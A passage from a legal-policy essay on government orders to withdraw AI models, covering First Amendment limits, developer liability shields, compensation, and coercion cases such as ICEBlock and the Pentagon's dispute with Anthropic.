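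Salib has the better argument about developers, because it is hard to see an answer as the company's message when nobody there knew the model would give it. But a withdrawal order would also affect users, and his argument is weaker for them, especially for someone who tells a model what to say in a political leaflet and then edits the draft. The government could reply that this person can use another model. That is a good reply if rival models are still on sale, but they might not be if the order covers every model with the same flaw.

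One court has come close to deciding the issue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot that played a character. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, including one for product liability, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

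Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She did hold that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU. That right would mean little if the output turned out not to be speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

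Other courts may soon have to decide whether the First Amendment shields AI developers from suits over their models' outputs. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked a federal court to reject that defense. Such suits seek damages after a death, whereas a withdrawal order would stop outputs in advance, so a judge could allow the suits and still block the order.

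### Recent laws on AI-generated images

Laws against fake sexual images have given courts more experience applying the First Amendment to AI. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

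The criminal part of the act is fairly narrow. For images of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and the act excludes images of public concern. The 48-hour removal rule has fewer protections, and civil liberties groups fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures because they don't have time to check each complaint. No court appears to have ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. Even if courts uphold it, it would be a limited precedent for withdrawing a model, because it requires platforms to remove a particular image but leaves the tool that made it running.

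A Minnesota law that took effect on August 1, 2026 forbids website operators and software developers from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original did not. xAI, whose Grok chatbot had caused the scandal over such images in January, sued three days before the law took effect. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. According to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state.

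On October 2 the Eighth Circuit paused Minnesota's nudification law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gives no reasons, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported, so it shows only that the judges were unwilling to leave the law in force during the appeal.

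Minnesota had a better model for its new law in its earlier ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state supreme court upheld in 2020 even under strict scrutiny. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the earlier law survived because it was narrowly written and exempted cases unlikely to cause harm. According to xAI's court filing, quoted in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the new law doesn't require that the person objected, that the company knew what was happening, or that anyone shared the image. The filing also says the law has no exemption for medical or artistic pictures and no protection for companies that police misuse. xAI could be in breach if Grok fulfilled a woman's request to show her in a bikini instead of a sundress.

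Courts have been harder on laws about political speech. In September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana's ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, identifies the problem as viewpoint discrimination and objects in the headline that the state made criticism part of the offense. Another federal judge had blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes in October 2024.

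### A model that helps people build weapons

Suppose government testers find that a hosted model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, including what to do when a step fails. An official orders the developer to take the model offline for seven days or until it blocks that help, whichever comes first.

Even if the outputs are speech and the order faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to meet, preventing mass deaths is a compelling aim. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a ban on helping foreign terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach the groups peaceful ways to settle disputes. Mark and Scher note that the government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass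 destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it in a violent crime. A developer rarely knows this about a user, so the comparison isn't exact, but the law shows that weapons instructions have never had complete protection.

The developer's better argument is that the order covers too much. Most users want help with homework or spreadsheets, and a filter on biology questions would let them keep using the model. Officials would have to show that no filter was ready, or that users could get around it. They should be able to do so in the first days, since Anthropic needed about two weeks to build its filter for Fable 5. Once a filter works, the case for keeping the whole model offline is much weaker.

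In *The Progressive* case, the judge accepted the government's claim that the article was dangerous, but the government couldn't keep the information secret. Similarly, if a rival's model or an open-weight one gave the same help, a withdrawal order would restrict speech without preventing the attack, and the developer would make that argument. Before officials act, testers should therefore compare the model with others and measure how much it adds to what a determined person can already find.

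The order could still fail if the judge applied the *New York Times* standard literally, because a demonstration that a model can help build a weapon doesn't prove that someone will use it within days. The government could answer that the Pentagon Papers were a history, while this model gives personal, working instructions and corrects the user's mistakes. That difference would probably persuade many judges, but no court has ruled on it.

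### A model accused of political falsehoods

Now suppose officials order the same developer to withdraw a model because its answers to users falsely claim that the president's party stole an election. The officials have records of thousands of such answers and worry that people will lose trust in voting.

This order would almost certainly fail if outputs are speech, because it restricts them for their political content and the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Four of the justices in the majority reasoned that the government could have countered such lies by publishing a list of the real recipients. Officials could likewise publish the election results and rebut the model's claims. Withdrawing the model would also cut off its accurate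 answers about politics and everything else it does.

Safeguards that work for withdrawal orders about weapons help much less when the order is about political falsehoods. Testers can check whether instructions produce a pathogen without considering the user's politics. But to find that a model spreads political falsehoods, officials have to decide which claims about their own government are true and which errors matter. They could order the withdrawal of a model that wrongly accused their party of fraud and ignore one that wrongly accused the opposition. A fast hearing doesn't solve this, because the judge would have to make the same political judgments.

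The government could persuade the court that outputs aren't speech and still lose. Even on Salib's view, users would have some right to receive them. And in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government can't single out one viewpoint for punishment, even within a category of speech that it may otherwise ban. An order that punished a model for criticizing the president's party would conflict with that rule.

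Officials do have narrower options. If a model falsely accuses someone of a crime, as Gemma did with Senator Blackburn, that person can sue for defamation. The Supreme Court has also written that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. If a model gave thousands of people the wrong election date, officials could have good grounds to demand a correction, even though the developer hadn't intended the error. They would hardly need to order the whole model withdrawn, since the developer could block questions about voting dates or send users to an official website.

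### Drafting a statute that could survive

Congress should define the harm by what people could do with a model's help, such as killing many people or disabling a power grid, and avoid terms like "misinformation" or "harmful content". *The FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, does this fairly well, because its threshold of deaths, injuries and property damage gives officials little reason to look at a model's politics. It is looser about timing, defining an imminent risk as "present or impending", which may be easier to prove than the direct and immediate damage Stewart had in mind.

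The official who issues a withdrawal order should have to explain in writing why the danger would be the same whatever opinions the model expressed. The statute could also forbid officials to consider viewpoint and require them to test comparable models in the same way. If a dangerous rival stayed on sale, that would then be evidence that officials had another motive. The official should also explain in writing why a smaller restriction, such as blocking one function, would not be enough. xAI's lawyers would find this the easiest element to attack if Congress copied Minnesota's approach.

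An order should also end quickly. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days, which is a long time to stop a service that millions of people use to read and write. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after a judge first stopped The New York Times from publishing. A one-week limit that only a judge could extend would be much easier to defend under *Freedman*.

Court review is the bill's weakest point. A developer could raise the First Amendment on the first day, but it would have to start the case itself, and *Freedman* requires the government to do that. In a 1990 case on licenses for adult businesses, three justices thought it was fair to leave applicants to sue because they had so much at stake. A developer losing $46 million a day would certainly sue. Its users may not have the money or time, though their rights may be the strongest in the case. Requiring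 the government to go to a judge within three days and prove its case there would protect users too.

A system of advance approval, like the one in the MONITOR Act, would need these safeguards even more because it could delay every new model, including those nobody has shown to be dangerous. An article reproduced by the advocacy group Encode raises the possibility that such a system would be an unlawful prior restraint. An emergency withdrawal power is easier to defend because officials would use it only after finding a danger in a particular model.

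## Liability of companies that comply

Even if a withdrawal order survives a First Amendment challenge, people who depended on the model could still sue the developer. A liability shield, a legal rule that protects a company from claims over what it did to comply with a government request or order, could block those lawsuits. How much a developer needs a shield depends on who could sue and how much they could win.

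Legion LegalTech sued the federal government, rather than Anthropic, within two weeks of the Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026. Legion, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, wanted a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). According to its complaint, "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had complied under threat of enforcement (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*).

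If Anthropic had agreed to the officials' request that afternoon, Legion could not have made that statement, and Anthropic would have been the obvious company to sue. No court ruled on the dispute because Legion dropped its suit after the models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane.

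### What contracts already cover

Developers have protected themselves well against claims by their business customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also suspend access because of an attack on the service, misuse by the customer, or a vendor's decision to cut Anthropic off.

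A government request is not one of the listed grounds. Anthropic could argue that it falls under "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", but a jailbreak that helps people attack hospitals is mainly a risk to the hospitals rather than to the Services. Anthropic could also end the contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice.

Even a customer that proved a breach would recover little. The terms exclude lost profits and the cost of a substitute, and they limit other damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer that spends $1 million a year loses its model for two weeks, the lost service is worth about $38,000, and a customer that pays by usage won't have paid for it at all. The main loss is the business the customer couldn't do, which the terms exclude. Customers also have to go to arbitration and can't join a class action.

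OpenAI's business terms similarly require arbitration and limit recovery to a year's payments, according to ConductAtlas's *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026). OpenAI does promise to "deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term" (ConductAtlas 2026), so a withdrawal could breach the contract, but the limit would still apply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that most contracts with AI providers broadly permit suspension for regulatory compliance.

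A customer may not have a right to a particular model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Anthropic's standard terms let customers use its services but don't name a model, and its older models stayed online. Large customers can negotiate stronger promises, but their contracts are usually secret.

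California law governs Anthropic's American contracts, and it doesn't let a company limit its liability for willfully injuring someone. But the state's supreme court held in April 2025 that a company can limit what it owes for a deliberate breach of contract if the breach violates no other legal duty. The amount customers claim for broken contracts, *K* in the earlier calculation, is therefore probably small for customers on standard terms.

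### Why an order excuses more than a request

Contract law often excuses a company that breaks a promise because the government ordered it to. The main American code for sales of goods excuses good-faith compliance with an order even if it later proves invalid, and courts apply a similar principle to services. Anthropic's terms also excuse failures caused by "circumstances beyond its reasonable control". An order with a criminal penalty easily fits that description, but a request the company was free to refuse does not.

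During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon informally asked the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to put military work first, and Eastern Air Lines received about 90 jets late. A jury awarded Eastern roughly $24.5 million, but in 1976 the Fifth Circuit threw out the award, holding that informal requests could excuse the delays as well as formal orders could. The government could have issued binding orders under the Defense Production Act if the company had refused. By the same reasoning, a request to withdraw a model might excuse a developer if the government could have ordered the withdrawal, even though an ordinary request would not.

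A developer that does more than an order requires may lose part of its excuse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June letter restricted only foreigners' access. Anthropic cut off Americans too. A company with only American employees could have argued that Anthropic was still allowed to serve it. Anthropic would probably have won, because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones and its terms require only a reasonable belief. But a developer that could have blocked only foreigners and shut everyone out for convenience would have a weaker defense.

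### Patients and shareholders

A developer's contract terms don't bind people who never signed the contract. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases, the developer withdraws the model overnight, and a patient dies waiting. The family would probably sue the hospital first for having no backup, but it could also sue the developer for negligence.

Courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers liable to everyone who depends on them. A tenant who fell on dark stairs during the New York blackout of 1977 sued the electricity company, Con Edison. The state's highest court rejected the claim in 1985, although Con Edison had been grossly negligent, because the landlord, not the tenant, was its customer for the stair lighting. California's supreme court held in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover purely financial losses. A patient physically injured because a model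 was withdrawn has a better claim than those businesses. If the developer knew that hospitals relied on the model and had hours to warn them but didn't, a jury might well find it negligent.

Shareholders would have difficulty winning a lawsuit over the decision to withdraw a model. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, generally defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it. Directors are more likely to be held liable if they defy a valid order, because knowingly breaking the law to make money violates their duty to the company.

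Misleading investors is a more serious risk. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that, four days after the shutdown, the government's ability to switch off Anthropic's product had become a problem for the company's planned stock market listing. A company that told investors its best model was secure while officials were demanding the model's withdrawal could face a securities suit, whether or not it complied. A liability shield shouldn't cover misleading statements to investors.

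### Four existing shields

Several provisions of American law protect companies from liability when they help the government or block harmful material. Congress designed each for a purpose other than withdrawing an AI model, and only one clearly covers switching off a service.

| Shield | What triggers it | Use in a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Section 707 of the Defense Production Act | A rule, regulation or order under the act | Covers compliance with an order under the act |
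| Stored Communications Act | Good-faith reliance on a warrant, court order, subpoena or similar authority | Covers giving officials customers' messages and records |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Monitoring or sharing that meets the act's conditions | Covers warnings about an attack |
| Section 230(c)(2) | A voluntary, good-faith decision to restrict material the company finds objectionable | Might cover blocking some answers |

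Section 707 is the strongest of these. It protects a company from damages or penalties for anything resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid, according to govinfo's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*. If officials used the act's doubtful allocation power, the developer could obey without first working out whether the order was lawful. But section 707 does not mention requests, and it covers only orders under that act. Anthropic couldn't have used it in June, because the Commerce Department had acted under export law.

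The Stored Communications Act of 1986 gives companies a complete defense to civil and criminal claims when they comply with certain government requests, such as a formal request to preserve records while officials seek a court order. The defense covers these requests because Congress wrote them into the statute. A legislature could do the same for requests to withdraw a model.

On December 5, 2026, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was in force but due to expire on December 11, a date set by a stopgap funding law (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Congress has already let the act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want its protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing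 law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

If the act lapses, companies keep their protection for information they have already shared but not for new warnings. A company with a new jailbreak to report, as Amazon had, would then have to consider whether the report could lead to a lawsuit. Even while the act is in force, its immunity covers watching for attacks and sharing what a company finds, but not shutting down a model.

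Section 230(c)(2) is part of a 1996 law on online services. It protects *voluntary* action, whereas section 707 covers compliance with orders. A developer that blocked answers about making weapons could argue that it had restricted objectionable material in good faith. It would have more trouble arguing that a whole model is material. If it had acted under a threat from officials, a customer could also argue that the decision wasn't voluntary. A developer that gave in to heavy informal pressure without receiving an order might therefore have no protection under either section.

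### What happened to the makers of Agent Orange

During the Vietnam War the US government used the Defense Production Act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide for clearing forests and destroying crops. The government prescribed the formula and threatened one of the companies, Wm. T. Thompson, with fines. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin in the product. In May 1984, hours before the trial, the companies agreed to a $180 million settlement. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of it and Thompson about $3.1 million, and the two companies had together spent more than $9 million on their defense.

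The two companies asked the government to reimburse them, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2 in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Thompson had argued that section 707 implied a promise to cover its losses, but Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the section "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". A company can use it to defeat a lawsuit, but if the company pays anyway, the section doesn't require the government to reimburse it. The Court added that federal officials generally can't promise open-ended payments that Congress hasn't funded.

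The companies might have won if they had gone to trial. Nearly 300 veterans and relatives stayed out of the settlement, and courts rejected their claims, partly because the companies had made the product to government specifications. But as Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out in dissent, the Supreme Court did not recognize that defense until four years after the settlement. In 1984 two trial judges had disagreed about it in this case. A company may still have to settle if it can establish its defense only after years of litigation.

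The scope of section 707 is still uncertain. In *Hercules* the government argued that the section protects a company only from claims by customers whose orders the company delayed to fill a government contract. The Supreme Court did not decide the question. If the government was right, section 707 would not stop the family of a hospital patient from suing a developer. A new law on withdrawal should therefore specify whose claims it bars and let a judge dismiss those claims at the start of a case.

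### Immunity for the telephone companies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration asked telephone companies to help intercept communications without the court orders that surveillance law normally required. Several agreed, while Qwest reportedly refused. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and customers filed dozens of lawsuits.

Congress ended those suits with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. A judge had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had helped in response to a written request or directive. That document had to state that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. The judge could check only whether substantial evidence supported the certification, and nobody had to show that the surveillance had been legal. A Senate report found that all but one of the letters to the companies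 relied on the attorney general's assurance that the program was lawful. The other relied on the president's counsel.

The immunity was fair to the companies in one respect, since they couldn't easily check a secret legal opinion during an emergency. But it ended the lawsuits most likely to test whether the program was legal. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011. The best-known suit against the government ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful, largely because the evidence was secret. The law also did nothing for Qwest, which had taken the greater risk by refusing to cooperate.

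A similar immunity for AI developers could let officials get a model withdrawn by asking, even when they had no power to order it. A customer who lost access to the model couldn't sue the developer, and might have no formal order to challenge in a case against the government.

### Choices in designing a shield

Congress would first have to decide whether to protect developers from liability when they comply with a request rather than an order. If it protected only those acting under orders, a careful company would ask for an order every time, and officials could no longer get a model withdrawn quickly with a phone call. But protecting compliance with every request would give officials less reason to use a procedure that involves a judge. A reasonable compromise is to protect compliance with requests for a short time. That protection could end at hour 72, when a judge reviews an order in the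 illustrative timetable, unless officials had issued an order by then.

Written certification is worth requiring even when the government is only making a request. An official would need only minutes to sign a statement naming the model, the hazard, the restriction and any legal authority for it. The public should eventually see the statement, unlike the certifications given to the telephone companies, which their customers never saw.

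Good faith should be a condition too, but Congress would have to define it narrowly. A developer should lose protection if it used the request as an excuse to drop an unprofitable product or gave officials false information to obtain an order, but not because it privately doubted the officials' evidence, as Anthropic did. The developer should also remain liable for carrying out the withdrawal carelessly, such as by failing to warn a hospital when it had time.

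Whether the shield should cover the harm that led to the withdrawal is more contentious. It should cover only losses that the withdrawal itself causes. Suppose a model has already helped criminals cause $1 billion in damage. If complying extinguished the victims' claims, the developer would have a strong reason to comply but less reason to prevent such damage. A developer that discovered the fault before officials did might also wait for them to contact it, since withdrawing the model unprompted would leave the claims in place.

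Another rule already gives developers some reason to act before they receive an order. In federal court, a person suing over a defect generally can't use a company's later repair as proof that the product was defective. Several courts have held that this protection doesn't apply when the government forced the company to act. A voluntary withdrawal is therefore harder to use against a developer than one the government ordered.

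### Recent liability bills

Bills in Congress would change developers' liability for harm caused by their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from many claims over AI errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used the system, as long as the developer published details of the model's design and limits. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would instead let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules and restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. The duty of care that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would also increase developers' liability.

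Neither 2025 bill appears to have passed. Both would affect withdrawal, though neither is about it. In terms of the earlier comparison, the AI LEAD Act would raise *L*, the developer's loss if its model is dangerous, and so make developers more willing to withdraw a suspect model. The RISE Act would lower *L* for professional uses. Shielding developers from customers' claims over a withdrawal would instead lower *C*, the cost of complying.

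The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. A company can defend itself by showing that a defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements. A developer that disabled a safety-critical function under an order from the European Commission could try that defense, but one that did so only on request probably couldn't.

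### Who should bear the loss

A liability shield leaves customers with losses from a withdrawal that they might otherwise have recovered from the developer, and the developer still loses its own sales. The alternative is for the state to cover these losses.

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a developer would struggle to show that a withdrawal is a taking. In 1942 the government closed many gold mines to free miners and equipment for the war effort. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had neither taken over the mines nor used them. The government did have to compensate the owner of a coal mine that it had seized and run to prevent a strike. An order to switch off a model resembles the gold mine closures, while an allocation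 order that put the developer's machines to work defending hospitals would be closer to the coal mine seizure.

When the government restricts property without taking it over, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a developer would find it hard to win compensation for an 18-day shutdown. Courts are also reluctant to make the government pay for stopping something harmful. In 1928 the Court let Virginia destroy cedar trees without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that harmed apple trees. That reasoning would be much less persuasive if the model turned out to be no more dangerous than its rivals.

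A developer that agreed to a request has an even weaker claim, unless it can prove coercion. After the government pressed General Motors and Chrysler to close dealerships as part of their 2009 bailout, the dealers sued the government for taking their property without compensation. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that pressure on the carmakers could support such a claim if it was coercive rather than persuasive. The dealers eventually lost because they couldn't show that their franchises would have been worth anything without the bailout.

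Legion and other customers would have an even weaker claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken a steel company's entire output during the First World War, which cost a buyer a valuable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the buyer because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A customer's contract with an AI developer is in much the same position.

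Congress would therefore have to authorize any broader compensation. Paying for every withdrawal would be expensive ($645 million in the two-week example), would reward companies that released dangerous models, and could make officials hesitate when they ought to act. Paying only when a court finds that officials lacked good grounds would avoid most of these problems and give the government a reason to check its evidence before acting.

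The Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds it destroys to stop a bird flu outbreak but not for birds that have already died, so farmers who report the disease early receive more. Congress could similarly promise partial compensation to developers that withdraw a model at once and report the flaw before anyone exploits it. If a withdrawal order was mistaken, customers have a better claim to public money than the developer does, because they had no say in the model's safeguards and a liability shield would stop them from suing the developer, the only possible defendant besides the government.

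## Mistaken and politically motivated requests

Compensation can cover part of the damage from a mistaken withdrawal, but preventing the mistake would be better. Officials can misread technical evidence, as Anthropic says they did in June 2026. They can also use safety as an excuse to punish a company or silence its users. A developer can refuse a bad request, but if it agrees, nobody else may ever learn that officials asked. A court can cancel a bad order, but the developer normally has to obey it until then.

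### When persuasion becomes coercion

Officials may argue with a company, show it evidence and criticize it in public, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to make it suppress speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent a distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked him in advance for cooperating and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, and it let the publishers sue although the commission had dealt only with the distributor.

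In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same rule to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's superintendent of financial services, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described illegal coercion. To tell a threat from an argument, judges look at the official's wording, tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Winning damages is harder. An appeals court gave Vullo immunity in 2025 because earlier cases had not clearly forbidden what she allegedly did.

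Vullo was free to enforce insurance law against Lloyd's, but not to use that power against the NRA's advocacy. By the same logic, an official could probably threaten a developer with a valid order over a model that helps hackers, but it would be illegal to threaten to cancel the developer's unrelated contracts because its model criticizes the president. The rule protects only speech, so a developer pressured over its model's hacking functions might have to argue instead that the officials had exceeded their legal powers.

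People who sue also have to show that officials caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they couldn't trace particular removals to officials or show that more were likely. The platforms had begun removing such posts under their own policies. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was legal. Customers who lost access to a model would have the same difficulty proving causation if the developer said it had acted for its own reasons.

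### The removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock was a free iPhone app that let people report where they had seen officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests immigrants for deportation. Officials began attacking the app in summer 2025, after CNN aired a story about it. On October 2, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that the Justice Department had contacted Apple that day "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that Apple had done so, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

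The removal took less than a day because Apple didn't contest the demand. Apple would lose almost nothing by dropping a free app from a small developer (*C* in the earlier comparison), and it could lose a great deal in a fight with the administration (*R*). The app's creator, Joshua Aaron, had the most to lose but took no part in the decision.

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials that December. He argues that they coerced Apple and illegally threatened to prosecute him. He says he gave up plans for an Android version after four officials publicly warned that he was under investigation. The government replies that officials merely criticized the app and that Apple had its own reasons for removing it. Its lawyers also object that Aaron has "nothing more than conclusory allegations" about what Bondi and Apple discussed (MediaPost, *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster*).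 Only the government and Apple know what they discussed, and neither wants to help him. In September 2026 Apple told a lawmaker that it had removed the app for safety (AppleInsider, *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker*, 2026).

The same-day removal and Bondi's own account make pressure the likelier explanation, though Apple may well have been worried about safety. Eight days before the removal, a gunman had fired on an immigration office in Dallas, and officials said he had searched for apps of this kind. The court has not reached the question of whether pressure led to the removal. By mid-November 2026, more than 13 months after the removal, the judge had not ruled on the government's request to dismiss the case.

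A similar suit, *Rosado v. Bondi*, went faster. Mark Hodges runs Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of immigration arrests, and Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group in Chicago that shared sightings of officers. Apple removed the app and Facebook removed the group in October 2025. Hodges and Rosado sued in February 2026. In April a judge found that officials had demanded the removals and hinted at prosecution, and ordered the government to stop (Gibson and Hefter, 2026). He called the officials' statements "thinly veiled threats", a phrase from *Bantam Books*.

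The government settled in November and accepted a permanent ban on such pressure, as Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported. The government also has to tell Apple and Meta, Facebook's owner, about the ruling. But Hodges and Rosado hadn't sued the companies, so the settlement doesn't oblige Apple or Meta to restore anything.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

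In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressured Anthropic to allow wider use of its Claude models, not to withdraw them. The dispute is still relevant to withdrawal because it left an unusually full public record of how officials treated a developer that refused them. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

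The department's terms allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it believed that Claude couldn't yet control weapons reliably and that surveillance law had not yet adapted to AI.

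On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be treating Anthropic as a danger in one case and as essential in the other.

Dario Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here."

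The Pentagon said it feared that a supplier could interfere with military operations. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for any exception to the two limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026).

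Anthropic answered that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and nobody contradicted this. That resolved the Pentagon's fear of sabotage during a battle, but not its concern that a future model might arrive with hidden flaws. It also means that Anthropic couldn't withdraw the installed copies at anyone's request, and only the Pentagon and its contractors could switch them off.

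Because Hegseth had used two procurement laws, Anthropic had to bring cases in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also held that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the risk to "a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, two judges suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify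 it. The same two formed the majority when the court upheld the exclusion by two to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep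 Claude out of its own systems, but the wider ban covering other agencies and contractors has failed in court.

### The damage to trust

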